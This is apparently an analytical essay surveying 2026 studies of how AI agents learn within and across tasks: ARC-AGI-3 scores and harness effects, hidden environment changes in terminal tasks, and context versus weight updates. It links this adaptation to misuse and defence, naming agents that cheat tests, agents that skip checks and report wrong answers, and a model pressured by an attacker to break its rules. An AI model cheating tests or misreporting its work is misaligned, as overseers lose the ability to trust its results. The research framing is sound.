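The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why these two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, did no better. In one game, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had seen what both controls did by its sixth move, but it never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, the brick-breaking arcade game. In a third game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept that theory in the second level, and never recovered.

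These are failures to learn, much as the sceptic would predict. The models detected what happened after each action but did not turn it into usable rules.

By early June the best score was still only 1.5%. The table shows how quickly it rose after that on the semi-private games.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
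| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The highest scores for the autumn models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% in November. That list does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results that the foundation released on 4 December, gives the standard scores for the October and November models. Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably comes from the harness that preserves reasoning, since its standard score is lower.

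Not every new model can do this. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored under 3% in October. But the ability is no longer confined to the largest commercial models. Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition with 72.56%, and according to Faisal, all the winning entries are open source and can run offline.

### What the harness keeps

In each row with two scores, the weights are the same but the surrounding software differs. Current models write out private reasoning before they reply, and the foundation's original harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

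OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing two settings in July. The company kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and it replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

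OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports them and the cost. The foundation now tests models both ways. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and compacting the record.

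The foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much this matters. OpenAI lets customers choose how much effort the model spends on reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the best at the highest setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The 99.9% came at a middling setting, and the highest setting gave 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap in the table. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again before each move. Extra effort helps, but keeping the earlier work is better and cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

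A similar problem affected some of the launch scores. The original prompt only implied that the model's reply would remain visible on the next turn. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with a bare action, which left them without notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation later made the prompt explicit but did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The early GPT and Gemini scores are therefore probably too low. But Claude models wrote out their reasoning in their replies and still scored below 1%, so missing notes can't fully explain the low scores.

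A low score on a test of learning within a task may therefore reflect the harness more than the model. This is a concern for misuse because a user can often improve a harness without access to the weights. The popular comparison of 7.8% in July with 99.9% in September also combines a change of model with a change of harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### How Astra played

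ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes the model kept while playing. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one game with coloured bars that grow and shrink, it recorded each bar's current length, where to click to change it, and an ordered list of the changes still to make. In another, it tracked the turn number and the player's position, direction and load. Earlier models had kept similar notes, but Astra's were more exact and held more information.

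The foundation also tried Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had not made this kind of check when it carried its wrong theory of clicking into the next level.

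These examples come from public games that had been online since the spring, so some of them may have been in Astra's training data. The scores in the table come from games that the foundation has not published.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, because it thought models would need much more exploration. Instead, it found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

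### Where the learning took place

Astra learned about the controls and goal of an unpublished game while playing it, without any change to its weights. For games of this kind, the premise that a model with fixed weights learns little within a task is false for the leading models of autumn 2026.

In the spring it was close to true. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The two differ mainly in their weights. Retraining could not teach Astra the rules of a game that its developer had never seen, but it could make the model much better at working out such rules. This is meta-learning on the scale of a commercial model. Retraining, which the sceptic dismisses as too late to help with a task in progress, had improved Astra's ability to learn within the task before the task began.

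The scores do not show what kind of training produced them. OpenAI could have got the same result with a larger model or with practice problems of its own, so the scores are not evidence that Astra learned from the experience of deployed copies, which is the form of retraining that the sceptic's conclusion is about.

The older models may also have had more of this ability than their scores suggest. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that has a model write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness reached about 99% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues reran the games with weaker scores using the stronger model and kept the better result. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% with the standard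 harness, though on the harder private games.

In that case people supplied part of the method, and a method people devise for one game may not carry over to others. In an example from the technical report, Duke University researchers built a harness while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of one other game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the score was 0% with or without it. Newer models seem to need less of this help. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry from Tufa Labs that ran a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a deliberately simple harness. The team credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model the game as images, and found that hand-built tools could make results worse.

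### Practice on similar games

A developer could train a model on an enormous number of generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, leaving it little to learn in the real test. The foundation believes something like this happened, on purpose or not, with its two older benchmarks, which used static puzzles made of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the code.

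Claude Opus 5 raised the same suspicion in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that, unlike earlier models, it was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. When Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, it scored 43.4, about level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre.

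Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said Opus 5 had improved on Witness more broadly, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expected the skill to spread as developers added more unusual practice cases, as had happened with coding.

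In Ning's first puzzle, the model stated the rules before it had touched the controls, so it had most likely recognised the kind of game from training. Recognition can't explain most of the autumn results, though, and the best evidence is the gap in scores between the harnesses. If Astra had already known the rules, losing its reasoning between moves should have had little effect on its score. At maximum effort it lost 36 points, and the best scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon fell by 30 and 48. Some of that loss may come from forgetting plans rather than rules, but either way the models were relying heavily on what they had worked out during the game.

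Practice on similar games would also matter less for danger than for the foundation's purpose. Chollet wants to measure general intelligence, and targeted practice spoils the measurement. A criminal using a model doesn't need its skill to be general if the developer's practice problems were close enough to the job. Witness suggests that the benefit of practice shrinks as games differ more from familiar patterns, but one set of puzzles and one model can't show how fast.

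### Games that wait for the player

The foundation does not regard even a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games are much simpler than the world. They have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can therefore learn what a key does in a given situation by pressing it once. If a key worked only 60% of the time, a player would need a few dozen presses to be reasonably sure that the true figure was not 40%. A real system may also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's last action.

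In terms of the four questions asked of any activity, the games have no responsive opponent, and the player can recover from most mistakes. The patrols in the maze game move, but they follow set rules, and nobody redesigns them after the player gets past them. ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't show whether a model learns fast enough when its opponent is learning too.

The games also make learning easier because a player knows from the first move that the rules are unknown and gets a tutorial level to start learning them. An agent doing routine office work gets no such warning when a familiar program starts to behave differently, and it may keep following the old rules for some time.

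## Familiar computer tasks with a hidden change

An agent starting a familiar computer task usually has a plan that has worked before, and no sign at the start that the plan will fail this time. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope with this. The agents worked at a terminal, a text window where they typed a command, read the output and typed the next command.

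Singh and colleagues use the term environmental novelty for a change that makes one assumption behind a working strategy false but leaves the goal and the test of success unchanged. Suppose an agent has always been able to save its results in a certain directory, though its instructions didn't guarantee this. If someone makes the directory read-only, the old commands fail, but the agent can still finish the task by restoring write access. Its instructions don't mention the change, so the agent has to infer it from what fails.

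### Breaking one assumption

A random change to a computer is a poor test because the agent may never use the changed part, or the change may make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wherever it needs a model.

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. AGNI drops the task unless at least one attempt succeeds.
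2. GPT-5.5 then reads the records of these attempts and lists what the working strategies took for granted, such as which files exist, which tools work and what the agent has permission to do.
3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. AGNI removes duplicates and proposals that look impractical or unlikely to matter.
4. It builds the altered environment and writes a new solution for it. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the tests and the original solution fails them.
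5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times and must succeed at least once. AGNI rejects the change if any successful attempt shows no sign of adapting, or if any attempt tries to cheat the tests.

The evaluation used 345 pairs of ordinary and altered tasks: 140 from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. One alteration blocks the usual command for keeping a server running in the background, although starting the server directly still works. Another stores log files in a different text encoding, so a search for "ERROR" finds nothing even though the word is there. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated 72% of the changes as clearly realistic.

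### How much the changes cost

Each model made five attempts at every task. The study compares the percentage of attempts that succeed on the ordinary task (P_base), on the altered task (P_novel), and on the altered task when the instructions state what has changed but not what to do about it (P_disc). It defines

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel,

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel,

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

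On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 97.0% of attempts at ordinary tasks and 74.5% at altered ones, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. Disclosing the change recovered between 59.2% and 82.1% of the gap across the seven models, with an average of 71.7%. At that average, GPT-5.5 would gain 0.717 × 22.5 = 16.1 points and reach 90.6%. The remaining 6.4 points would reflect the difficulty of dealing with a change the model already knew about.

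The table gives success on ordinary and then altered tasks, in percent.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
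| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

The average gaps are 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points. The small gap on Terminal-Bench 2 is a little misleading, because models that rarely succeed can drop only a few points. Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps there, but Mistral lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi about a sixth. As a share of successes, the average losses on the three sets are 37%, 41% and 29%.

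How well a model does on ordinary tasks does not reliably predict how well it does on altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary version of Endless Terminals, but more than 12 points lower than they did on the altered version.

GPT-5.5 lost between a tenth and a quarter of its successes when tasks contained a hidden change, which would inconvenience a user but hardly stop them. The same model made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3. The difference is probably because an altered task usually requires the agent to learn only one new fact. If one command for starting a server is blocked, for example, the agent already knows several other ways to start it from retraining between versions, and only has to learn from the context that the command is blocked.

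### Noticing, diagnosing and fixing

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the attempts on altered Endless Terminals tasks step by step. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and fixed or got round it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Grok also repeated an approach that had just failed in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

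The study concludes that agents often encounter evidence of a change but fail to diagnose it. This describes Grok well. GPT-5.5's rate of fixing changes, however, was only three points below its rate of recognising them, so most of its failures probably came from the fifth of attempts in which it never recognised the change.

Some changes cause no error message, so an agent can detect them only by checking its own work. In the task with the altered log files, one GPT-5.5 attempt searched for the target words, found none, searched again and reported zero. An attempt by the weaker GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as a possible error, looked at the raw bytes, identified the encoding and produced the right counts. In another task, GPT-5.5 built a web service, checked that the program file existed, and stopped without running it. A different GPT-5.5 attempt launched the program and discovered that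 a changed setting prevented it from starting.

Agents can also ignore useful surprises. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) reports that agents on Terminal-Bench came across a ready-made solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. That may be partly a good sign, since a model trained not to cheat might leave the solution alone on purpose.

More reasoning between commands often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved too, but its gap stayed close to 50 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost about four points at high effort.

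### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether retraining a model can improve how well it adapts within a task. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 terminal tasks. In some runs all the tasks were ordinary, and in others AGNI had altered half of them. None of the final evaluation tasks appeared in the training sets.

The table below gives the results on Endless Terminals. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the fraction of the model's ordinary success that remains when something has changed.

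| Training | Ordinary tasks | Altered tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half altered, each paired with its original | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Paired, with each command labelled by purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Practice on ordinary tasks improved the model's success on ordinary and altered tasks in the same proportion, so it became no better at coping with change. Replacing half of the practice tasks with altered ones more than doubled its success on altered tasks, with almost no loss of success on ordinary ones. This is a small, controlled case of meta-learning in a language model.

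In the last row, the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This seems to have helped by making it consider what each command was for. Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a failure if it had followed the failure with a command labelled as diagnosing or revising. The model then used those labels after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but more of its commands failed and its success rate on altered tasks dropped to 25%.

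Training without altered environments can help too. A model trained with ECHO, a method that also teaches it to predict what the terminal will print, succeeded on 68.7% of ordinary tasks and 26.3% of altered ones, keeping 38% of its ordinary success rate. The study describes this as a failure to close the gap, and a gap of 42.4 percentage points did remain, but the model became better at adapting.

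The main doubt is how far the skill extends, because the same pipeline produced the changes for training and evaluation. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, training with paired altered tasks raised success on altered tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%. For the larger Qwen3-14B, success rose from 2.9% to 5.5%. These rates nearly doubled, but both models still failed about 95% of the time. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, also found that small agents trained with unchanging tools did worse when tools, formats or rules changed, and they too propose adding disturbances to the training data.

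None of this training used experience from deployed copies. But AGNI starts from records of successful work, and deployed agents produce such records in large numbers. If a developer had permission to use these records and was able to rebuild the environments, it could find the assumptions its agents rely on most and train the next version to cope when those assumptions fail.

### What the test leaves out

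The selection of tasks affects the results in both directions. An altered task could enter the evaluation only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once. This excludes changes that GPT-5.5 always fails to handle, so the gaps are too small as a measure of adaptation to changes in general. But AGNI also discards every change that leaves the original solution working, as many software updates do. The gaps therefore apply only to changes that break the original solution, and do not measure how often an agent will meet one.

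At least 90.7% of each model's attempts on altered tasks touched the changed part, so the assumptions were relevant to other models even though they came from GPT-5.5's attempts.

Each task had only one change, whereas an active defender would change something else once the agent had found a way around it. The models tested are also no longer the strongest. The study's version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's far higher score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models would have smaller gaps.

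### Changes after the work has begun

AGNI makes its change before the agent's first command. *SWE-Shift* (2026) made changes while coding agents were working, and the newest models did badly. All 17 systems scored zero in two groups of tests. In one, a tool, permission or session changed partway through and made earlier calls invalid. In the other, the systems' evidence described an outdated state of the workspace, and they had to obtain new evidence before going on. When a hidden fact or constraint emerged during the work, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra 14.9%.

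This is the best support so far for the premise that fixed-weight models adapt poorly within a task, though the zero scores should be interpreted with some caution. The agent had to find the new interface and leave unrelated parts of the session untouched. When strong and weak systems all score zero, the grading may be too strict to show partial success.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives more graded results. Agents chose among four responses to each of a series of cases, and a hidden rule determined which response was best. The agents could test invented cases to work out the rule. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. A new factor replaced one of the old ones, and another old factor began to count in the opposite direction. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62.

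Among the six models that did clearly better than chance, scores fell by an average of 27 points immediately after the change. By the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. But removing the change raised the overall average by only about 6 points and barely helped GPT-6 Sol, so much of the difficulty was in learning the first rule. The harness also contributed to the low scores by deleting finished cases from the context. When Wang and colleagues kept those cases, four models gained more than 15 points. Qwen3.8-27B got worse, apparently because it relied on old cases that no longer applied.

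Brief faults made little difference to coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). The agents repaired 60.8% of problems under normal conditions, 61.5% when the version-control program Git failed temporarily, and 60.0% when their working environment did. An agent only needs to retry after a temporary fault, but retrying is the wrong response to a blocked command, so the agent has to judge whether a failure will last.

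*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) combined the two problems. It gave 28 tools meaningless names, so that agents had to learn by trial what each did, and then reassigned a quarter of the names before each new task in a session of five. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 sessions despite the reassignments, but none when the tools also failed at random and some tasks had to be finished within ten actions.

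Sonnet 5's success with the reassigned names depended mainly on persistence. The seven moved names always changed places in a cycle, so an agent could trace where a tool had gone by calling the old name, seeing which tool answered, and then trying that tool's old name. This takes at most six extra calls. A task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is

1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4) = 71%,

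where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. The expected cost is therefore 0.71 × 6 = 4.25 calls per reassignment, or 17 over the four in a session. Sonnet 5 used about 78 more actions per session than it did when the names stayed the same. The comparison is slightly unfair, since tracing needs a complete map of the tools and Sonnet 5 had worked out only about 22 of the 28 by the end of the first task. Even so, Toh and colleagues found that agents generally searched through the names instead of following the pattern, and that more reasoning mostly produced more searching. Such a search is affordable when a wrong call costs nothing, but much less so when each one might set off an alarm.

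Software around the model can do some of the adapting instead. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed the inputs of tools, added outdated examples and put similar tools alongside the right one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B then made correct calls in 58.0% of cases on one benchmark. They added a harness that checked each call against the current tool description and sent specific errors back to the model for one repair. This raised the rate to 80.5%. In a separate run, asking the model to try again gave 61.0%. The harness needed no retraining, and each repair took about 13 seconds.

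## Carrying experience to the next task

A coding agent that spends Monday finding its way around a company's software may get another job in the same software on Tuesday. Monday's experience can help with Tuesday's task, without the weeks of retraining that the sceptic contrasts with learning within one task. The harness can put records or notes from earlier tasks into the context. The operator can also make a weight update during use, training a small change into this one copy. Agents that run at the same time can read one another's work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates the practice of storing lessons and skills outside the weights to 2023, while research on training one network on a sequence of tasks goes back to the 1980s.

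### Context against weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares context updates with weight updates under the same conditions. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bug reports for one code library, 21 filing jobs in a simulated set of apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. The tasks in each environment share details that a newcomer must find out, such as where the code is or how an app's commands work.

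The agent worked through the tasks one at a time, in five different orders per environment. It made sixteen separate attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them and practised the same task for another round or two before moving on. Any improvement in the score therefore had to come from earlier tasks.

In the context condition, before the new task, the harness replayed earlier attempts, including the agent's actions, the responses and the final result. The replayed attempts could take up about 76,000 tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four policies for choosing which attempts to keep. The harness kept either the best attempt from every round or only successful ones, and when space ran out it either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones.

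For the weights, they tried two training methods, which both leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its round and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. SDPO, a form of self-distillation, gives a second copy of the model a hint, such as a successful attempt or the error feedback, and trains the first copy to make the same predictions without the hint. The four context policies, the two training methods and their eight combinations made fourteen mechanisms.

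The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Mechanism | Code library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Best context policy with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

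Replaying successful attempts added 20.6 points, and GRPO then added only 2.2 more, which is not much larger than the standard errors of the two averages (1.0 and 1.3 points). The evidence for combining replay with GRPO is better under the policy that kept failures and stopped adding when full. With that policy, GRPO raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 series of tasks.

Context probably accounted for most of the improvement because the agent mainly needed facts, and a record of an earlier attempt contains them exactly. In the app environment, agents with replayed attempts soon looked up almost no documentation. In one laboratory task, agents with replayed attempts looked around about twice per attempt and succeeded in all sixteen attempts, while agents trained with GRPO looked around about five times per attempt and succeeded in five of sixteen.

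Training stores a fact slowly because each update makes some choices only a little more likely. GRPO also learns nothing from a round in which every attempt gets the same reward, because no attempt is better than the average. If all sixteen attempts at a hard task fail, there may be nothing to reinforce, but a failed attempt in the context can still show where a file is. GRPO alone did slightly better than the best context policy in the database environment, which had twice as many tasks as the others and so gave small changes more time to add up.

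### Agents that stop checking

Replayed experience also led the agents to skip checks. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people and request the shares of the other three. An agent with replayed attempts found the right people but asked each for $31.25 instead of $29.75, and finished without checking the requests. An agent also trained with GRPO calculated the share correctly and read the requests back before finishing. It succeeded in all sixteen attempts, while the agent with replayed attempts alone succeeded in ten.

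GRPO had a similar effect in the other environments, where agents checked their work more often but still made few unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that rewards correct the shortcuts that the context encourages. They neither forced agents to check nor prevented them from checking, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the checks.

An agent that has stopped checking is less likely to notice a hidden change like those Singh and colleagues introduced. Experience from one environment can also be misleading in another. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved stored attempts between environments, the attempts improved results in the code library but worsened them in the apps.

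### Writing notes for a successor

A 9-billion-weight model is much weaker than the models that people worried about AI danger fear most. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models from spring 2026 on series of related tasks in six fields. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names. Halfway through, the names and some of the formats change.

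Their measure of learning compares an agent that keeps its experience with the same agent starting fresh each time:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. The same model with a notepad that it had to update reached 18.2%. A system using ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons, reached 8.6% and cost more than any other. Keeping the full history worked better than having the model decide what to keep, at least while the history fit in the context. Agents also tended to keep wrong early beliefs even when feedback contradicted them.

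An online essay, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, explains why notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and say it in very few words. It must also guess how the fresh copy will react, since some models bring up an old note where it is irrelevant. The essay proposes that a model leave a few short memories that are always in the context, and longer documentation on disk. Developers could train this skill by having a model write notes after a task and scoring how well a new copy does with them, though the author has not tried it.

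The essay also estimates how long the space for memories would last. If a context holds a million tokens and each task needs half of it, 500,000 remain for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens, would fill that space in 50 days, while adding only 1,000 tokens a day in total would fill it in 500 days. When a new version arrives, it can take over the notes and shorten them. The model can start applying a lesson on its next task, while the developer is still training a version with better general skills. Keeping such notes requires no access to the weights.

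### When changing the weights works better

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result from Mirtaheri and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-8B, another small model, sets of complicated rules to follow while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted as the defending model improved. The system trained an adapter on the defender's conversations and loaded each update while the defender was running, without a new release.

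Without adaptation, the defender kept to its rules in 27.2% of cases. With examples from earlier conversations in its context, the rate was 24.1%, while the best weight updates raised it to 75.2%. Those final figures include scenarios the defender had already practised. On scenarios it had not yet seen, the best weight updates still did much better, at 61.2% compared with 28.3% for examples in context.

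The best training method was SDPO, which had done worse than no adaptation in Mirtaheri's study. The results probably differ because this defender had to learn a general habit of sticking to its rules under pressure, since a record of the last attack doesn't contain the words of the next one. The experiment used only 100 scenarios and one model, but it is a direct example of a defending agent that learns during use while its opponent changes too. An attacker could use similar software, but only with a model whose weights it can change.

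*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of change and tests eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. These include GRPO and SDPO, as well as GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, and SDFT, which trains the model on new material while keeping its predictions close to its earlier ones.

| Kind of change | Best results | Problems with other methods |
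|---|---|---|
| New subjects in turn: using tools, finance, biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA learned finance quickly, then lost nearly all of the gain during biology |
| Facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia | GRPO learned new facts with little harm to old ones | GEPA learned the most new facts but spoiled some that had not changed; SDFT spoiled more |
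| Predicting share prices from annual reports as markets drift | SDFT reached about 62% on later years | GRPO and GEPA got worse on later years |
| Chains of email tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones | Both an ACE playbook and training on successful records helped | Success still fell close to zero for chains of ten steps |

GRPO had trouble predicting share prices because a good prediction often gets a bad result by chance, and the method reinforces the wrong answer. SDFT changes predictions conservatively, which helps when each example provides little information but hurts when a fact has become false.

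Harrington and colleagues conclude that rewriting the prompt is not enough in most of these settings. Context may have done better elsewhere because the replay method keeps the whole record, while GEPA reduces experience to a set of instructions. The tasks in Mirtaheri's study also stayed in one environment, so old records remained accurate. Context seems to work best for facts about a stable environment, and weight updates for habits and for skills that must carry over to new subjects. This pattern is tentative and comes from models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Stronger models may get more out of their context, as the effect of the harness on game scores suggests.

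Past learning can also do more harm than good if it keeps pulling the learner towards old answers, and *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) derives a task length beyond which this happens. Suppose old habits prevent 20 mistakes at the start but cause one extra mistake every ten steps. After 200 steps the extra mistakes cancel the benefit, and from then on a learner who started from nothing has made fewer mistakes in total. Stale experience may therefore be good enough for a short attempt at a similar target, while an agent on a long job needs some way to discard it.

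### Weight updates within hours

The sceptic's premise that retraining takes longer than the task depends on the release schedules of general models. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developer trains it on whether users accept its suggestions and releases new versions throughout the day. Each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One update cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the share users accepted by 28%.

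If such a system's whole retraining delay is four hours, the timescale model implies that a lesson that stays true for a week (168 hours) helps in 1 − 4/168, or 98%, of encounters. With a nine-week delay, it would help in none. But Cursor Tab is unusually easy to retrain quickly, because each prediction takes a moment, the user responds almost immediately, and there are hundreds of millions of predictions. Break-ins that each take three days and happen twice a year give a system far fewer results to learn from, and each result takes much longer to arrive.

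Weight updates can even happen within a single task. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, work on one hard problem at a time and trained it on its own attempts. Each run had 50 training steps, with 512 attempts per step, and cost about $500. The researchers needed only one excellent answer per problem, so their method favored the best attempts far more than ordinary reinforcement learning, which is designed to raise the average score. They also started many attempts from promising earlier solutions.

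The model wrote a program for one common graphics processor that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It also slightly improved the best known bound in a problem posed by Erdős. In both cases a computer could score every attempt, and bad attempts did no harm. Few of the activities that worry people allow 25,600 attempts at the real target without consequences, though an attacker may be able to practise on a copy.

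### A habit that spreads between agents

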